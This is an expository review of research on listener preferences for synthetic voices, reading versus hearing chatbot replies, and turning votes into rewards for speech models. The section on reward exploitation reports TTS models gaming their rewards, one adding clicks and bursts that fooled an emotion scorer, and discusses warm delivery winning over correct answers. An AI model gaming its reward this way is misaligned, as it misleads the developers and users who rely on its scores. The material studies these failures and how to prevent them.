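The private share was lower, at 0.59, for speech directed at a baby. People usually talk to babies in a higher, warmer and more sing-song voice, so this style is close to an extreme of warm, expressive delivery. The adults agreed about it more because of what Bruder and Larrouy-Maestri called a "shared dislike" in an interview with the Royal Society. They rated it 3.81 on average, the lowest of any style, compared with 4.83 for the adult-directed readings, and one participant called it annoying. Acted cheerfulness may also put listeners off, since those in a small test by Huo and colleagues chose happy speech over neutral speech only 41% of the time.

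Listeners' favorite speakers in one speaking style were not their favorites in the other (a correlation of −0.07). A developer who picks the most popular voice in a neutral reading and then makes it sound affectionate could end up with an unpopular voice.

The 0.75 figure may overstate how much taste matters in other settings. All the speakers were women with classical training, and similar voices give listeners less to agree about. Most listeners probably could not understand the Portuguese either. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (Lavan and Sutherland, 2024) used more varied speakers and languages that its listeners understood. About 490 people each rated a set of voices twice for a single trait, such as trustworthiness or friendliness. In the first experiment, 84 German speakers said the opening words of a greeting, and personal and shared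 judgments contributed about equally to ratings of both traits. In the second, 72 minor celebrities from Canada and Australia spoke naturally in interviews. There, personal judgments mattered more than shared ones for trustworthiness and about as much for friendliness.

Personal judgments counted for more on every trait in the second experiment. Lavan and Sutherland suggest that natural speech gives each listener more to base an impression on. But the celebrities also said different things, so some listeners may have been reacting to the words.

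Listeners with different tastes can disagree about the same synthetic voice. VOICE-H raters used words such as "breathy" and "sultry" in 179 comparisons, 80 of which involved Cartesia's Sonic 3.5. One rater said it was like listening to erotica, and another praised its sex appeal. Listeners who speak different languages can also disagree. In an earlier round of the benchmark, Askable Labs found that Spanish raters called the Inworld TTS-2 model robotic in 4% of comparisons and French raters in 14%. The Spanish comments praised its intonation and the French ones criticised it. The model may speak Spanish better than French, so this is not clear evidence that national tastes differ.

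A large poll can produce a stable ranking even when listeners disagree. Anand and colleagues found that 100 to 200 raters were usually enough to reproduce their full study's ranking of systems. If 60% of people prefer a warm voice and 40% a level one, a poll of 101 people would put the warm voice ahead about 98% of the time. A company that followed the result would give 40% of users the voice they like less.

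## Does hearing replies instead of reading them change which one wins?

When two voices read the same words, a vote can show which delivery people like but not whether hearing an answer instead of reading it changes how they judge it. One way to study that is to have one voice read different answers and check whether listeners pick the same winners as readers. This matters to developers because, as *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) points out, they have mostly trained chatbots on the preferences of people who read the replies.

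### The same 100 pairs, read and heard

Broukhim and colleagues took 100 requests, with two replies to each, from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models. They randomly assigned participants to either read the replies or hear them in a single synthetic voice. After attention checks, 48 readers and 46 listeners remained, and about nine people in each group judged each pair. Both groups followed the same steps, except that only listeners had a slider for sound. Reading a pair took a little over half as long as hearing one, but both groups found the task equally difficult.

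The researchers counted the reply with the higher average rating for content as the winner. Readers and listeners agreed on the winner for 53 of the 100 requests, which is close to the 50 expected by chance (p = .31).

Two panels that both read the replies might not agree much more often than a reading panel and a listening panel do. Broukhim and colleagues checked this on 30 of the requests by repeatedly splitting a panel in half at random. The two halves picked the same winner 54% to 56% of the time, whether the panel had read or listened. Half a panel is noisier than a whole one, and a rough calculation from these figures suggests that two full panels doing the same task would agree about 60% of the time. The count of 53 has a margin of error of about 10 either way, so it doesn't by itself show that hearing changed the winners. Two such panels may agree more than 60% of the time, however,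 because ratings were less consistent on those 30 requests than on the full set.

Two other results are better evidence of a difference. The researchers' statistical model fitted the ratings much better when it let the effect of listening vary between requests. Listening did not favour one kind of reply overall, but it could move a preference by nearly half a standard deviation in either direction, depending on the request.

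Readers and listeners picked different winners for 68% of the 40 requests that make no sense without the previous turn, such as "Why did he do that?", compared with 35% of the 60 that stood alone. Unrelated choices would differ about half the time, so 68% suggests that the two groups sometimes wanted opposite things. Listeners may have found it harder to connect a spoken reply to a conversation they had read. The researchers divided the requests in several ways, so this result needs replication.

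The oven question is a standalone question with a factual answer. Among the study's 25 factual questions, the winner differed between reading and listening 36% of the time. Creative and open-ended requests showed larger differences, but the type of request did not reliably predict the size of the difference (p = .22).

### How many listeners make a reliable panel

Broukhim and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random inconsistency. For a single rater, it was 0.31 in audio and 0.24 in text, both usually considered poor. Averaging over the whole panel raised it to 0.81 in audio, which counts as good, and 0.74 in text, just short of good.

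These figures fit the formula for averaged ratings that applied to judgments of trustworthy voices. By that formula, three listeners or four readers are enough to reach 0.5, the usual cutoff for moderate agreement, and seven listeners or ten readers are enough to reach 0.75, the usual cutoff for good agreement. Broukhim and colleagues' advice to use about nine raters is sensible, since nine falls between seven and ten.

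A panel with good agreement can still be unsure which of two replies is better. The intraclass correlation covers all 200 replies, so some of the agreement may come from differences between requests. For example, nine people can agree that both replies about one topic are excellent and both about another are poor, but split over the winner within each pair. A single listener's ratings matched the full panel's winner for only 60% of requests.

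People agreed more when an AI model gave the two replies very different scores. In the fifth of requests where the AI's scores were furthest apart, a single listener picked the same winner as the panel 76% of the time, compared with 52% in the fifth where they were closest. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using two raters instead of three for the clear cases, which would cut the cost of rating them by a third.

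The habit of rating the later reply higher also makes raters look less consistent with one another. If half the panel hears A last and the other half hears B last, this habit pushes the two halves towards opposite votes. Broukhim and colleagues think this is why agreement on the choice of A, B or a tie was close to zero on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They recommend collecting ratings on a slider, because researchers can correct those ratings for order afterwards but cannot correct a single vote.

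### What listeners want from the words

Cho and colleagues found that people judge the wording of a reply differently when they hear it than when they read it. They generated replies to 80 requests with GPT-4, and three people scored each reply on six qualities from 0 to 2, both as text and as audio. Each rater did the two tasks in random order.

Listeners and readers gave nearly identical scores for relevance, helpfulness and accuracy. Listeners scored the replies lower for length (1.44 compared with 1.70), amount of information (1.59 compared with 1.72) and ease of understanding (1.77 compared with 1.84). When people marked a reply down for length or information, about nine times in ten it was because the reply was too long or gave too much information. The accuracy scores are weak evidence of whether listeners miss errors, since both groups averaged over 1.95 out of 2 and GPT-4 had probably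 made few errors.

Broukhim and colleagues found that both listeners and readers rated longer replies higher, but the increase was about 40% larger for readers (p = .045). Listeners can't skim or see at a glance how much work went into an answer. Huo and colleagues found that 15 listeners had almost no preference for richer wording, although their question was about the quality of the speech, not the answer.

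The three requests with the largest disagreement show how the same words can come across differently. The table gives the average content ratings:

| Request | How the replies differed | Readers' ratings of A and B | Listeners' ratings of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interesting fact about fishes | A gave three facts, B gave one | 82 and 48 | 58 and 91 |
| A six-month storyline for professional wrestling | B told a richer story but crowned the champion after three months and broke off partway | 73 and 45 | 73 and 90 |
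| Something lighter to watch | B made a reasonable recommendation, then added an invented continuation of the conversation | 66 and 68 | 75 and 34 |

One reader praised the three fish facts as what the user had asked for, while a listener complained that the reply had gone off course because the user wanted only one fact. In the film request, listeners had to sit through stray dialogue that readers could skip.

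The wrestling request is the most worrying of the three for anyone who relies on listeners to catch mistakes. Reply B broke the user's instructions, yet listeners rated it 17 points above the reply that readers preferred. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that a story's structure is harder to check over 72 seconds of narration than on a page. One listener noticed glitches in B but still preferred it for the story. A wrong oven temperature is different because it takes a second to say and the listener needs only to know the right number. These examples are the three most extreme out of 100, each based on about nine people per group, so the differences would probably shrink in a repeat study.

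The listeners' written reasons are consistent with their ratings. Listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often than readers did, while readers used "detail" more often. The researchers take this to mean that hearing a reply makes people consider whether it serves the user, while reading it makes them examine the content more closely.

### Twenty thousand pairs judged by ear

After the survey, Cho and colleagues built SpeechPref, a collection of about 20,000 pairs of replies with listeners' choices. To vary the replies, they used three language models, four sets of instructions and three randomness settings, along with human-written answers. Annotators could not see the text and had to hear the request and both replies in full, in random order, before saying which reply was better and by how much.

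The researchers then trained two small open models, Falcon and OLMo, on these choices. They also gave the models instructions based on advice for radio journalists, such as using simple sentences and avoiding lists of names and numbers. In new comparisons, listeners preferred the adapted models' replies or rated the two replies as tied about three-quarters of the time.

Brevity was only part of what listeners liked. OLMo's replies shrank from 211 words to 96 on average, but Falcon's grew from 45 to 51 while becoming easier to follow. When Falcon's fully trained version beat a version given only the instructions and examples, the most common reasons were a better follow-up question (37%), a more conversational tone (28%) and a more succinct answer (26%). But some of its replies were too short. When asked which nation had once ruled Goa, it said only "Portugal" and lost to GPT-4, which added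 some information about Goa.

SpeechPref has two limits as evidence about how people judge by ear. Only the survey compared listening with reading, so nobody knows which of the 20,000 winners would have lost if annotators had read the replies instead. Annotators also had to match the researchers' judgments on ten trial items before they could join, and those who fell short received feedback and tried again. Their choices therefore partly reflect the researchers' idea of what suits speech.

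Cho and colleagues studied what an assistant should say and left pitch, timbre and speed to future work. The "more conversational" replies that listeners liked were conversational in their wording, with phrases such as "Would you like more information about it?" Such friendly phrases are part of a reply's content, although they may win votes for much the same reason as a friendly voice.

### Smaller gaps between replies

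When listeners in Broukhim's study chose a winner, their ratings of the two replies were 27.9 points apart on average, compared with 41.7 points for readers. The median gap was 20 points for listeners and 34 for readers.

The researchers describe this as a lower decision threshold, meaning that listeners needed a smaller difference to pick a winner. It could also mean that replies seem more alike when people hear them. Listeners did not tie more often than readers, declaring ties 34% of the time in a subset of 30 requests, compared with 36% for readers. They also don't seem to have merely used less of the scale, because the difference remained when the researchers divided each gap by that rater's own spread of ratings. But listeners did rate the replies about 7 points higher than the people in the original PRISM conversations had, while readers matched those people almost exactly. Higher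 ratings leave less room at the top of the scale for a better reply to stand out.

The gap matters when developers turn ratings into training data. If a developer treated any difference under 25 points as a tie because that works well for written replies, more than half of the listeners' decisions would become ties, compared with fewer than half of the readers'. Broukhim and colleagues recommend setting a separate cutoff for speech or keeping the ratings as they are.

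### When the sound affects the rating

Two findings in this study come closest to a bias toward delivery, and neither shows one clearly.

Listeners' ratings of a clip's sound are linked to their ratings of its content, which may be a halo effect. Researchers could rule out some of the other explanations by having one group rate the sound and another rate the content, as Schirmer and colleagues did for trust and tone of voice. The effects of length and order barely changed after adjusting for how good people thought the clips sounded.

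If poor sound lowers content ratings, the same replies should score lower in a worse-sounding voice. In a follow-up with 30 of the requests and 48 new listeners, Broukhim and colleagues had three more synthetic voices read the replies. Listeners rated the audio quality of one of them, Serena, 18.5 points lower than that of the original voice. There is indirect evidence that they rated the content lower too. Two AI models scored the replies 10 and 16 points higher than listeners did for Serena, compared with 3 and 12 points higher for the original voice. But the AI models may have changed their scores in response to the new voice, and 30 requests are too few to tell the voices apart reliably on this measure.

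The second finding is that the most expressive voice, from a system called Chatterbox, seemed to widen the gap between the two replies. The table gives results for the 30 requests. The last column shows how strongly longer replies attracted higher ratings, and a larger number means that length counted for more:

| How people received the replies | Words per minute | Pitch spread (semitones) | Average gap (points) | Effect of length |
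|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | – | – | 41.4 | 5.3 |
| Original female voice | 158 | 2.8 | 29.3 | 4.7 |
| Male voice from the same software | 144 | 4.1 | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| Serena | 131 | 3.0 | 26.1 | 3.0 |
| Chatterbox | 200 | 5.4 | 36.7 | 6.7 |

After adjustment for differences between requests and raters, Chatterbox's gap was 6.9 points wider than the original voice's. That would close about 61% of the distance between listening and reading, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5 points narrower to 19 points wider. Scaling each gap by the rater's own spread gave p = .011 for the difference, or .079 after correction for the number of comparisons.

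Something other than expressiveness could also explain the gap. Chatterbox came from different software, had a different speaker and was the fastest voice. Across the four voices, the gap widens as speaking rate rises, but it does not follow the order of pitch spread. The male voice, for example, had almost 1.5 times the original voice's pitch spread but a slightly narrower gap. Length may also matter more in a fast voice because a long reply takes up less of the listener's time. With only four voices, three of them close together, the evidence for speed is no stronger than the evidence for expressiveness.

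Chatterbox's average pitch also varied more from clip to clip, by about one semitone compared with roughly a quarter of a semitone for the original voice. Some of the wider gap could therefore come from small accidental differences in how Chatterbox read the two replies.

The gap also varied with whether people read or heard the conversation. In a different set of 30 requests, it was 32 points when people read everything, 19 when they read the earlier conversation and heard the replies, and 29 when they heard both, with different voices for the user and the assistant. Listeners may distinguish more sharply between replies when they can hear who is talking, but the difference between the two listening conditions was not quite significant (p = .053).

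### Why one voice cannot show warmth beating content

Because the same voice read both replies, a wider gap means only that listeners distinguished between them more strongly, not that they preferred the more expressive one.

Suppose that in the oven example the correct temperature is worth 20 points to a listener and an audible smile is worth 25. If only the wrong reply has the smile, it wins by 5 points. If both replies have the smile, or neither does, the correct reply wins by 20, so comparing those two cases can't show that the smile is worth more than the right answer.

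Changing the voice for a whole group of listeners doesn't solve this, because warmth can make a worse answer win only if that answer is delivered more warmly than the better one. A different voice could make listeners pay more or less attention to content, which would change the 20 points, and the Chatterbox result may be an example. Keeping the voice constant was the right choice for the main study and the follow-up, which were designed to test whether listening changes judgments of content.

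### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had listeners compare better and worse spoken answers, each in both a warmer and a plainer voice. Three studies come closest. Girard and colleagues varied the voice but kept the words the same. Chen and colleagues asked about content and delivery separately, but the replies came from two models that could differ in both. Westby and colleagues combined true and false clues with a human and a robotic voice, but they did not vary warmth, and their teams could find out whether the clues worked.

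The nearest recent study of AI speech, *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), is about medical advice. In it, 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, and heard a recommendation that either agreed or disagreed with them. The voice was either human-like, with breaths and hesitations, or flat and machine-like, with both set to the same loudness. People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the recommendation disagreed with them and 1.2% when it agreed. The voice made no reliable difference (the smallest p value for any effect of voice was .282), although people heard the two voices as very different.

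This is some evidence that a more human delivery does not override what a recommendation says, but it doesn't settle whether warmth can make up for a bad answer. None of the diagnoses counted as correct, so a recommendation could agree or disagree with someone without being better or worse. Each voice also gave its advice alone, so listeners never had to choose between two. The "ähm" sounds in the human-like voice might even have worked against its warmth, since listeners often hear hesitation as doubt.

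Research on teaching has come closer to answering this question. After the 1973 experiment with an actor who gave a lecture full of contradictions, researchers filmed lectures that varied in how much they covered and how expressively the lecturer spoke. In an early experiment of this kind, students rated fuller lectures higher only when the lecturer was dull, although they also learned more from fuller lectures when the lecturer was lively.

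The effect of expressive delivery seems to depend on whether students have a reason to care about the content. Marsh and Ware, in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, analysed an experiment that varied the lecturer's expressiveness, how much content the lecture covered, and the students' incentive to learn. When the incentive was most like that of a real class, expressiveness raised only ratings of enthusiasm, while fuller coverage raised both ratings of the lecturer's knowledge and exam scores. Without an incentive, expressiveness affected every rating and exam scores more than coverage did.

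People paid to rate spoken replies rarely need the answer themselves, so they are probably more like the students without an incentive. The comparison is loose because an expressive lecturer uses gestures and humour as well as the voice, and the students rated one lecture at a time rather than choosing between two.

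## How does a preference for delivery become a reward for a speech model?

A vote between two spoken replies affects users only when a developer acts on it, either by ranking products or by training a speech model to produce more replies like the winners.

### From votes to a changed model

The usual training route has five steps, and delivery can enter at every one of them.

1. The developer produces two or more replies to the same request. If they come from different systems or voices, they differ in delivery as well as content. Even a single system will usually read the same text a little differently each time.
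2. Listeners choose. The question and the guidelines set how much the voice should count, and listeners may let it count for more.
3. The developer turns the choices into labels, often by taking a majority vote and discarding ties. The label does not record how close the vote was.
4. The developer fits a reward model to the labels, or skips this step and trains on the pairs directly. A reward model that takes in audio can pick up any sound that tends to go with winning, including sounds that listeners did not care about.
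5. The developer updates the speech model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Training favours whatever raises the score most easily, which may be the voice.

The best-known way of skipping the reward model is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It keeps a frozen copy of the speech model from before training. For each reply, let g be the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the reply has become than it was under the frozen copy. DPO then adjusts the speech model to raise

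P(winner beats loser) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(g_winner − g_loser)))

for every pair in the data. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β × g in place of the strength score, so the speech model acts as its own reward model. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Some developers also replace the listeners with automatic scores. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a system that generates several candidate replies for each turn of a conversation, uses a set of automatic scores to pick winners and losers, and applies DPO. A related method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs no pairs. It scores a group of replies automatically and makes those above the group's average more likely. Both methods avoid the cost of listening tests, but the automatic scores often come from models trained on listeners'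 ratings, so the speech model can still learn the listeners' preference for delivery.

### How a warmer reply beats a better one

Suppose that listeners weigh content and delivery in the same way every time, and that the log-odds of choosing reply A over reply B are

1.0 × (content gap) + 0.8 × (delivery gap)

where each gap is A's quality minus B's. A is the better answer by 0.5, and B is warmer by 1. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is that of the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds are 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so A wins 1 / (1 + exp(0.3)), or 43%, of single votes. If both replies had the same voice, A would win 62%.

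A developer who worries about unreliable votes might collect more of them and take the majority. The table gives the results for independent raters:

| Raters per pair | Better reply wins when the voices match | Warmer, worse reply wins when the voices differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 57% |
| 3 | 68% | 61% |
| 9 | 78% | 68% |
| 101 | 99% | 93% |

More raters help in the first case because they average out lapses of attention and other random error. In the second case they work against the developer, because most listeners lean towards B and a larger panel is more likely to choose it. A panel of nine, about the size Broukhim and colleagues recommend for reliable ratings, would pick the worse answer about two times in three. High agreement between raters, a common check on the quality of preference data, would not reveal the problem.

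Majority votes also make preferences look stronger than they are. If a developer fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the decisions of panels of nine, the gap between B and A comes out at 0.74 instead of 0.3. Gaps due to content grow by about the same factor of 2.5, so one unit of warmth still makes up for about 0.8 units of content, as it did for a single listener.

What happens next depends on how much the speech model's own replies vary. In the ideal case, DPO and many reward-model methods lead to the same result, in which

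new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

If content and warmth of delivery each follow a bell curve and vary independently, this formula raises the average of each by its weight times its variance, divided by β. For example, if β is 1 and a model's replies have a standard deviation of 0.5 in content and 1 in warmth, average content rises by 1.0 × 0.25 = 0.25 and average warmth by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Warmth rises over three times as much, even though listeners give content more weight, because the model's replies already vary more in warmth than in content.

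Content still improves in this example. Training would make answers worse only if the model's warmer replies already tended to have worse content. If the correlation between warmth and content is ρ, the change in content is 0.25 + 0.4ρ, which is negative only when ρ is below about −0.63. So a listener bias toward warmth does not by itself make a model less accurate. For accuracy to fall, there must also be a fairly strong trade-off between warmth and content in the replies the model can produce, or the developer must have no better answers for listeners to choose from.

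### What the datasets let vary

A reward can only reflect differences that appear in the data. In *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the two clips in a pair always contain the same text, and six open-source TTS models generated the recordings. The dataset has 99,000 pairs in Chinese, English and a mixture of the two. Over two months, 69 professional annotators marked whether each clip read its text correctly, then rated on a five-point scale which clip sounded more natural and human-like. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third was added if they disagreed.

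In the guidelines, the researchers ask for intonation that is "natural and expressive, not flat or mechanical", so annotators who preferred expressive delivery were partly following instructions. The researchers also told annotators to ignore minor errors in individual words when judging naturalness. Both instructions are sensible for software that reads out someone else's text. But a developer who used the resulting reward to train a voice assistant would reward it for how it speaks, regardless of what it says.

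Even with these instructions, when one clip was much harder to understand than the other, annotators tended to judge the clearer one more natural too. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped pairs whose word error rates (the share of words that speech-recognition software gets wrong) differed by 12 points or more, which cut the 79,000 pairs with a clear winner to 44,000. Annotators also agreed less often about expressive speech, such as emotional, accented or whispered recordings. They were unanimous on 44.3% of pairs made from these recordings, compared with 54.5% of pairs made from ordinary ones. Most annotators were native Mandarin speakers, and the researchers say the data mainly reflect the preferences of Chinese and Chinese–English bilingual listeners.

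They then trained two reward models and tested them on 1,000 pairs on which the annotators had fully agreed. A standard Bradley–Terry model picked the listeners' choice 72.7% of the time, and a model that writes out its reasons before choosing did so 77.2% of the time. The second model's errors included choosing a clean but robotic clip over a slightly noisy but lively one. A reward model can therefore understate listeners' preference for lively speech as well as exaggerate it.

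*SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for whole conversations. Each of its 13,356 pairs is meant to vary either delivery or wording, but not both. In 10,856 pairs, one version is a recording of people talking and the other is a synthetic reading of the same words. In the other 2,500, one synthetic voice reads both a dialogue in a written style and a rewrite in a spoken style, which adds fillers and broken-off sentences but keeps the meaning.

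Lu and colleagues picked the winner of each pair by a rule, without asking listeners. The human recording beats the synthetic one, and the spoken style beats the written one. The first half of the rule is doubtful as a measure of preference, since listeners in the customer-service study and the VOICE-H benchmark often preferred a synthetic voice to the recorded speaker. When three people rated 20 randomly sampled pairs, their ratings matched the rule 76.7% of the time. The larger of the two reward models matched it 96.7% of the time on the full test set. Because the model follows the rule more closely than the raters did, a speech model trained on its scores would move towards sounding like a recorded human whether or not people like that more.

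Lu and colleagues also warn that a reward model can learn the recording conditions as a shortcut and score a clean studio clip above a noisy one with better dialogue. They added a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero, so that the model learns which of two similar recordings is better and not which kind of recording scores highest. To check that the model was not simply detecting one TTS system's flaws, they tested it on three others, and the larger model was right 91% to 98% of the time. Because that test changed only the synthetic side of the pairs, the model could still be recognising something about the human recordings, such as the background of a YouTube video. Its perfect score on the YouTube pairs makes this worth checking. Lu and colleagues have not yet trained a speech model on these scores.

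The third dataset, ChatReward-30K, comes from *WavReward* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2025). It contains 30,000 short exchanges with several replies to each user, and every reply has a score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 wrote the words and TTS systems spoke them. A reply scores 1 if the content is wrong, 3 if the words are suitable but the tone or voice is wrong, and 5 if both are right. Five human experts then checked and adjusted the words, the audio and the scores.

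This is the only one of the three designs with a rule for trading off content and delivery, and the rule puts content first. Under it, the cheerful "190 degrees" would score 1 and the bored "177 degrees" at least 3. However, GPT-4 was instructed to write wrong replies that were "irrelevant and incorrect", so a reward model trained on them may mostly learn to detect irrelevant replies, which are much easier to catch than a plausible sentence with one wrong number.

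Ji and colleagues trained an audio language model to reproduce the scores. Its accuracy on held-out examples was 91.5%, up from 55.1% before training (a later version of the paper gives 53.4%). Accuracy was lower on 120 real conversations with two existing systems (80.8%) and on exchanges where the user's mood was only implied (74.3%). The researchers point out that a reasonable emotional response is hard to define in such cases.

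| Dataset | What differs between the replies | What decides the winner |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge | How TTS models read the same text | Annotators, asked which clip sounds more natural and human-like |
| SDiaReward, 10,856 pairs | Human or synthetic speech, same words | A rule that the human recording wins |
| SDiaReward, 2,500 pairs | Spoken or written style, same synthetic voice | A rule that the spoken style wins |
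| ChatReward-30K | Whether the words fit, and whether the tone fits | A rule that wrong words score below a wrong tone, with expert checks |

None of these datasets records people choosing between a good answer in a plain voice and a worse answer in a warm one, so they can't show how listeners weigh content against delivery. A reward model trained on them has no information about that trade-off beyond the rule its designers wrote. Comparisons of whole products do contain such pairs, but each comparison yields a single vote that doesn't separate the effects of content and delivery.

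### When expressiveness is the target

Some developers set out to make speech more expressive, because speech models often sound flat. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Ear*, built a scorer called DeEAR that rates expressiveness from 0 to 100. It combines three estimates:

- emotion, which the researchers define as arousal, or how excited the voice sounds;
- prosody, for which the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the training labels;
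- spontaneity, or how unscripted the speech sounds, with a penalty for suspiciously clean clips unless they come from the most spontaneous class of recordings.

Three annotators scored 480 clips for overall expressiveness, and the researchers used these scores to learn how to combine DeEAR's three estimates. On new clips, DeEAR's scores correlated strongly with people's ratings (a rank correlation of 0.86).

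Lin and colleagues used DeEAR to pick about 14,000 utterances (51 hours) that scored above 63.5 from five collections of emotional dialogue. They trained a speech model on this selection, and its average DeEAR score rose from 2.0 to 23.4. Ten native speakers then compared the new model with the old one. They judged the new one more expressive 78.5% of the time and the old one 10% of the time, and the rest were ties.

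So the method works for its stated aim, but listeners were asked about expressiveness, not which reply they preferred or whether it was right. Because it defines emotion as arousal, a furious voice can also score as high as a delighted one. Schirmer and colleagues found almost no link between arousal and trust, so a higher DeEAR score need not make a voice more trusted or better liked. DeEAR's developers also propose using it as a reward for choosing among a model's outputs. Because DeEAR penalizes clean audio, a model might then get a higher score by adding a little noise.

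Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, train a speech model without human raters. The model writes one reply, speaks it several times, and scores each version for emotion, prosody and naturalness. It compares these scores with that of a plain TTS reading of the reply, and trains on the versions that score above and below the plain reading. Versions that speech-recognition software cannot transcribe accurately fail regardless of their score. The words are the same in every version, so this stage doesn't reward the model for changing its answer to sound warmer. The model's own scores decide what counts as an improvement, so it is an open question whether the emotion they favor is what listeners find suitable.

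*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to pairs in which recorded human speech beats generated speech. The reward model receives only a summary of each clip's prosodic style. A second reward covers pronunciation, because a speech model trained on style alone might neglect it.

### When a speech model exploits its reward

Reward hacking happens when training raises a reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report a case in emotional speech. They started from CosyVoice2, a Chinese TTS model, and a reward model that recognises emotions in speech. When the request was for a happy voice, the TTS model received a higher reward the more confident the reward model was that the result was happy.

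Such rewards have an unusually strong effect under DiffRO, the training method. DPO and GRPO use only information about which outputs did better, while DiffRO works back through the reward model to calculate which small changes to the output would raise the score, so it can quickly find a weakness in the reward model. In this case, the TTS model began to produce mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" and "t". These made the speech worse, but the reward model treated them as signs of emotion.

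To make the reward model harder to fool, the researchers retrained it on 10,000 recordings of one Mandarin speaker in five emotions, with three changes:

- They softened the labels, so that a happy recording counted as 92% happy and 2% each of the other emotions. This discourages extreme confidence.
- They laid part of one recording over another and split the label according to how long and how loud the added part was. This makes the reward change gradually, so a tiny alteration no longer produces a large jump in score.
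- They worked out which small disturbance to the reward model's internal representation of a clip would mislead it most, and trained it to give the right answer anyway.

Twenty native speakers rated 50 new sentences from each version of the TTS model, from 1 to 5. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Training | Emotional expressiveness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
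| Ordinary training on the emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO with the first reward model | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| DiffRO with the retrained reward model | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

Compared with ordinary training, the first reward model made the voice more expressive but slightly less natural, while the retrained one improved both. The differences in naturalness are small, and the intervals for ordinary training overlap with those for both DiffRO versions, so the averages alone are weak evidence of reward hacking. The clicks and bursts are better evidence, since no listener would want them. The retrained reward model also recognised emotion better in three other collections of recordings. The gain was largest in one of the two Chinese collections (from 64.4% to 81.7%) and small in the English one (from 66.0% to 68.0%). Most of the improvement came from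 mixing recordings. The third change helped on one collection and slightly lowered accuracy on the other two.

Other researchers have found the same problem with other rewards. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained speech models on one automatic quality score at a time. The score approached its maximum while independent judges and a listening test both showed that the speech was getting worse. In *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), training on one reward often raised that reward but made other qualities worse.

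Exploiting a reward can also make a voice flatter. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) reports an experiment that rewarded a TTS model for speech that software could transcribe correctly. Transcription errors fell to the lowest level of any version tested, but the pitch flattened towards a monotone that listeners found unnatural. Perhaps the flattest reading was the least likely to be mistranscribed. When the researchers added a reward for resembling the target speaker, errors rose again and some recordings went on long after the text had ended.

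The common remedy for reward hacking is to combine rewards, since a trick that raises one score is less likely to raise several. Asonitis and colleagues found that a plain average of several quality scores resisted hacking where single scores did not. *FlowTTS-GRPO* assigns each training prompt to one of several rewards at random, which avoids putting the scores on a common scale. But adding more measures of delivery does not reward accuracy. If a voice assistant's rewards are naturalness, emotion and recording quality, their average does not measure whether it gives the correct oven temperature.

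### Fooling the reward model and pleasing the listener

The clicks in the emotional TTS experiment and the warm wrong answer about the oven have different causes. The clicks arise because the reward model predicts listeners' preferences incorrectly and the speech model learns to exploit the error. The wrong answer could be rewarded even if the reward model predicted those preferences perfectly. Listeners like warmth enough to choose a worse answer, and training teaches the speech model to follow that preference.

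The usual check, playing the trained model's speech to new listeners, catches only the first problem. New listeners will complain about clicks but not about a bias they share with the original listeners, and in the worked example they would prefer the warm, wrong reply just as often. A more accurate reward model would remove the clicks, but it would pass on the listeners' preference for warmth more faithfully.

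The evidence is also stronger for exploitation than for warmth displacing accuracy. Researchers have documented exploitation in several speech systems, with different rewards and training methods. For warmth displacing accuracy, there is evidence for only some of the steps. Listeners often, though not always, prefer livelier delivery, and an authoritative synthetic voice made people in the Mandarin study more likely to choose false claims. None of the training studies above tested the remaining step by training a speech model on votes that mixed warmth with content and counting its factual errors before and after.

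Most of them could not have done so, because they trained TTS models, which do not decide what to say. The closest they come is measuring whether a model reads its text correctly. Zhang and colleagues trained a new TTS model in four ways, three of which used their naturalness preferences. In those three, the share of clips without reading errors rose from 84% to 90% or 91%, and listeners found the speech slightly more natural. This is reassuring evidence against a simple trade-off between delivery and accuracy, but reading "177" correctly does not show that a model can work out that 177 is the answer.

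The risk also depends on how a system is built. Many assistants write a reply with a language model and pass the text to a TTS model. If the developer uses votes on the voice to update only the TTS model, a preference for warmth cannot change the answer. It can change the answer in an end-to-end system, where one model produces both words and sound and an update to one may alter the other. Chen and colleagues avoid this by applying preference training only to the words and training the sound separately on examples. Even then, warmth can enter through friendlier phrasing if the preferences are not about the words.

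In the worked example, rewarding warmth harmed content only when warmth and content quality were strongly opposed in the model's own replies. A developer can check for this before training by generating many answers to questions with known solutions, scoring each for warmth and correctness, and seeing whether the warmer ones are wrong more often.

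## Do automatic judges of speech share the listeners' bias?

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so a developer who changes a voice every week can't run a large one each time. Many developers therefore use a speech judge, an AI model that listens to speech and returns a score or a preference. They use its output to rank systems, select training examples, or provide the reward in training. If the judge shares the listeners' bias, replacing them doesn't remove it, and the judge may also add other biases.

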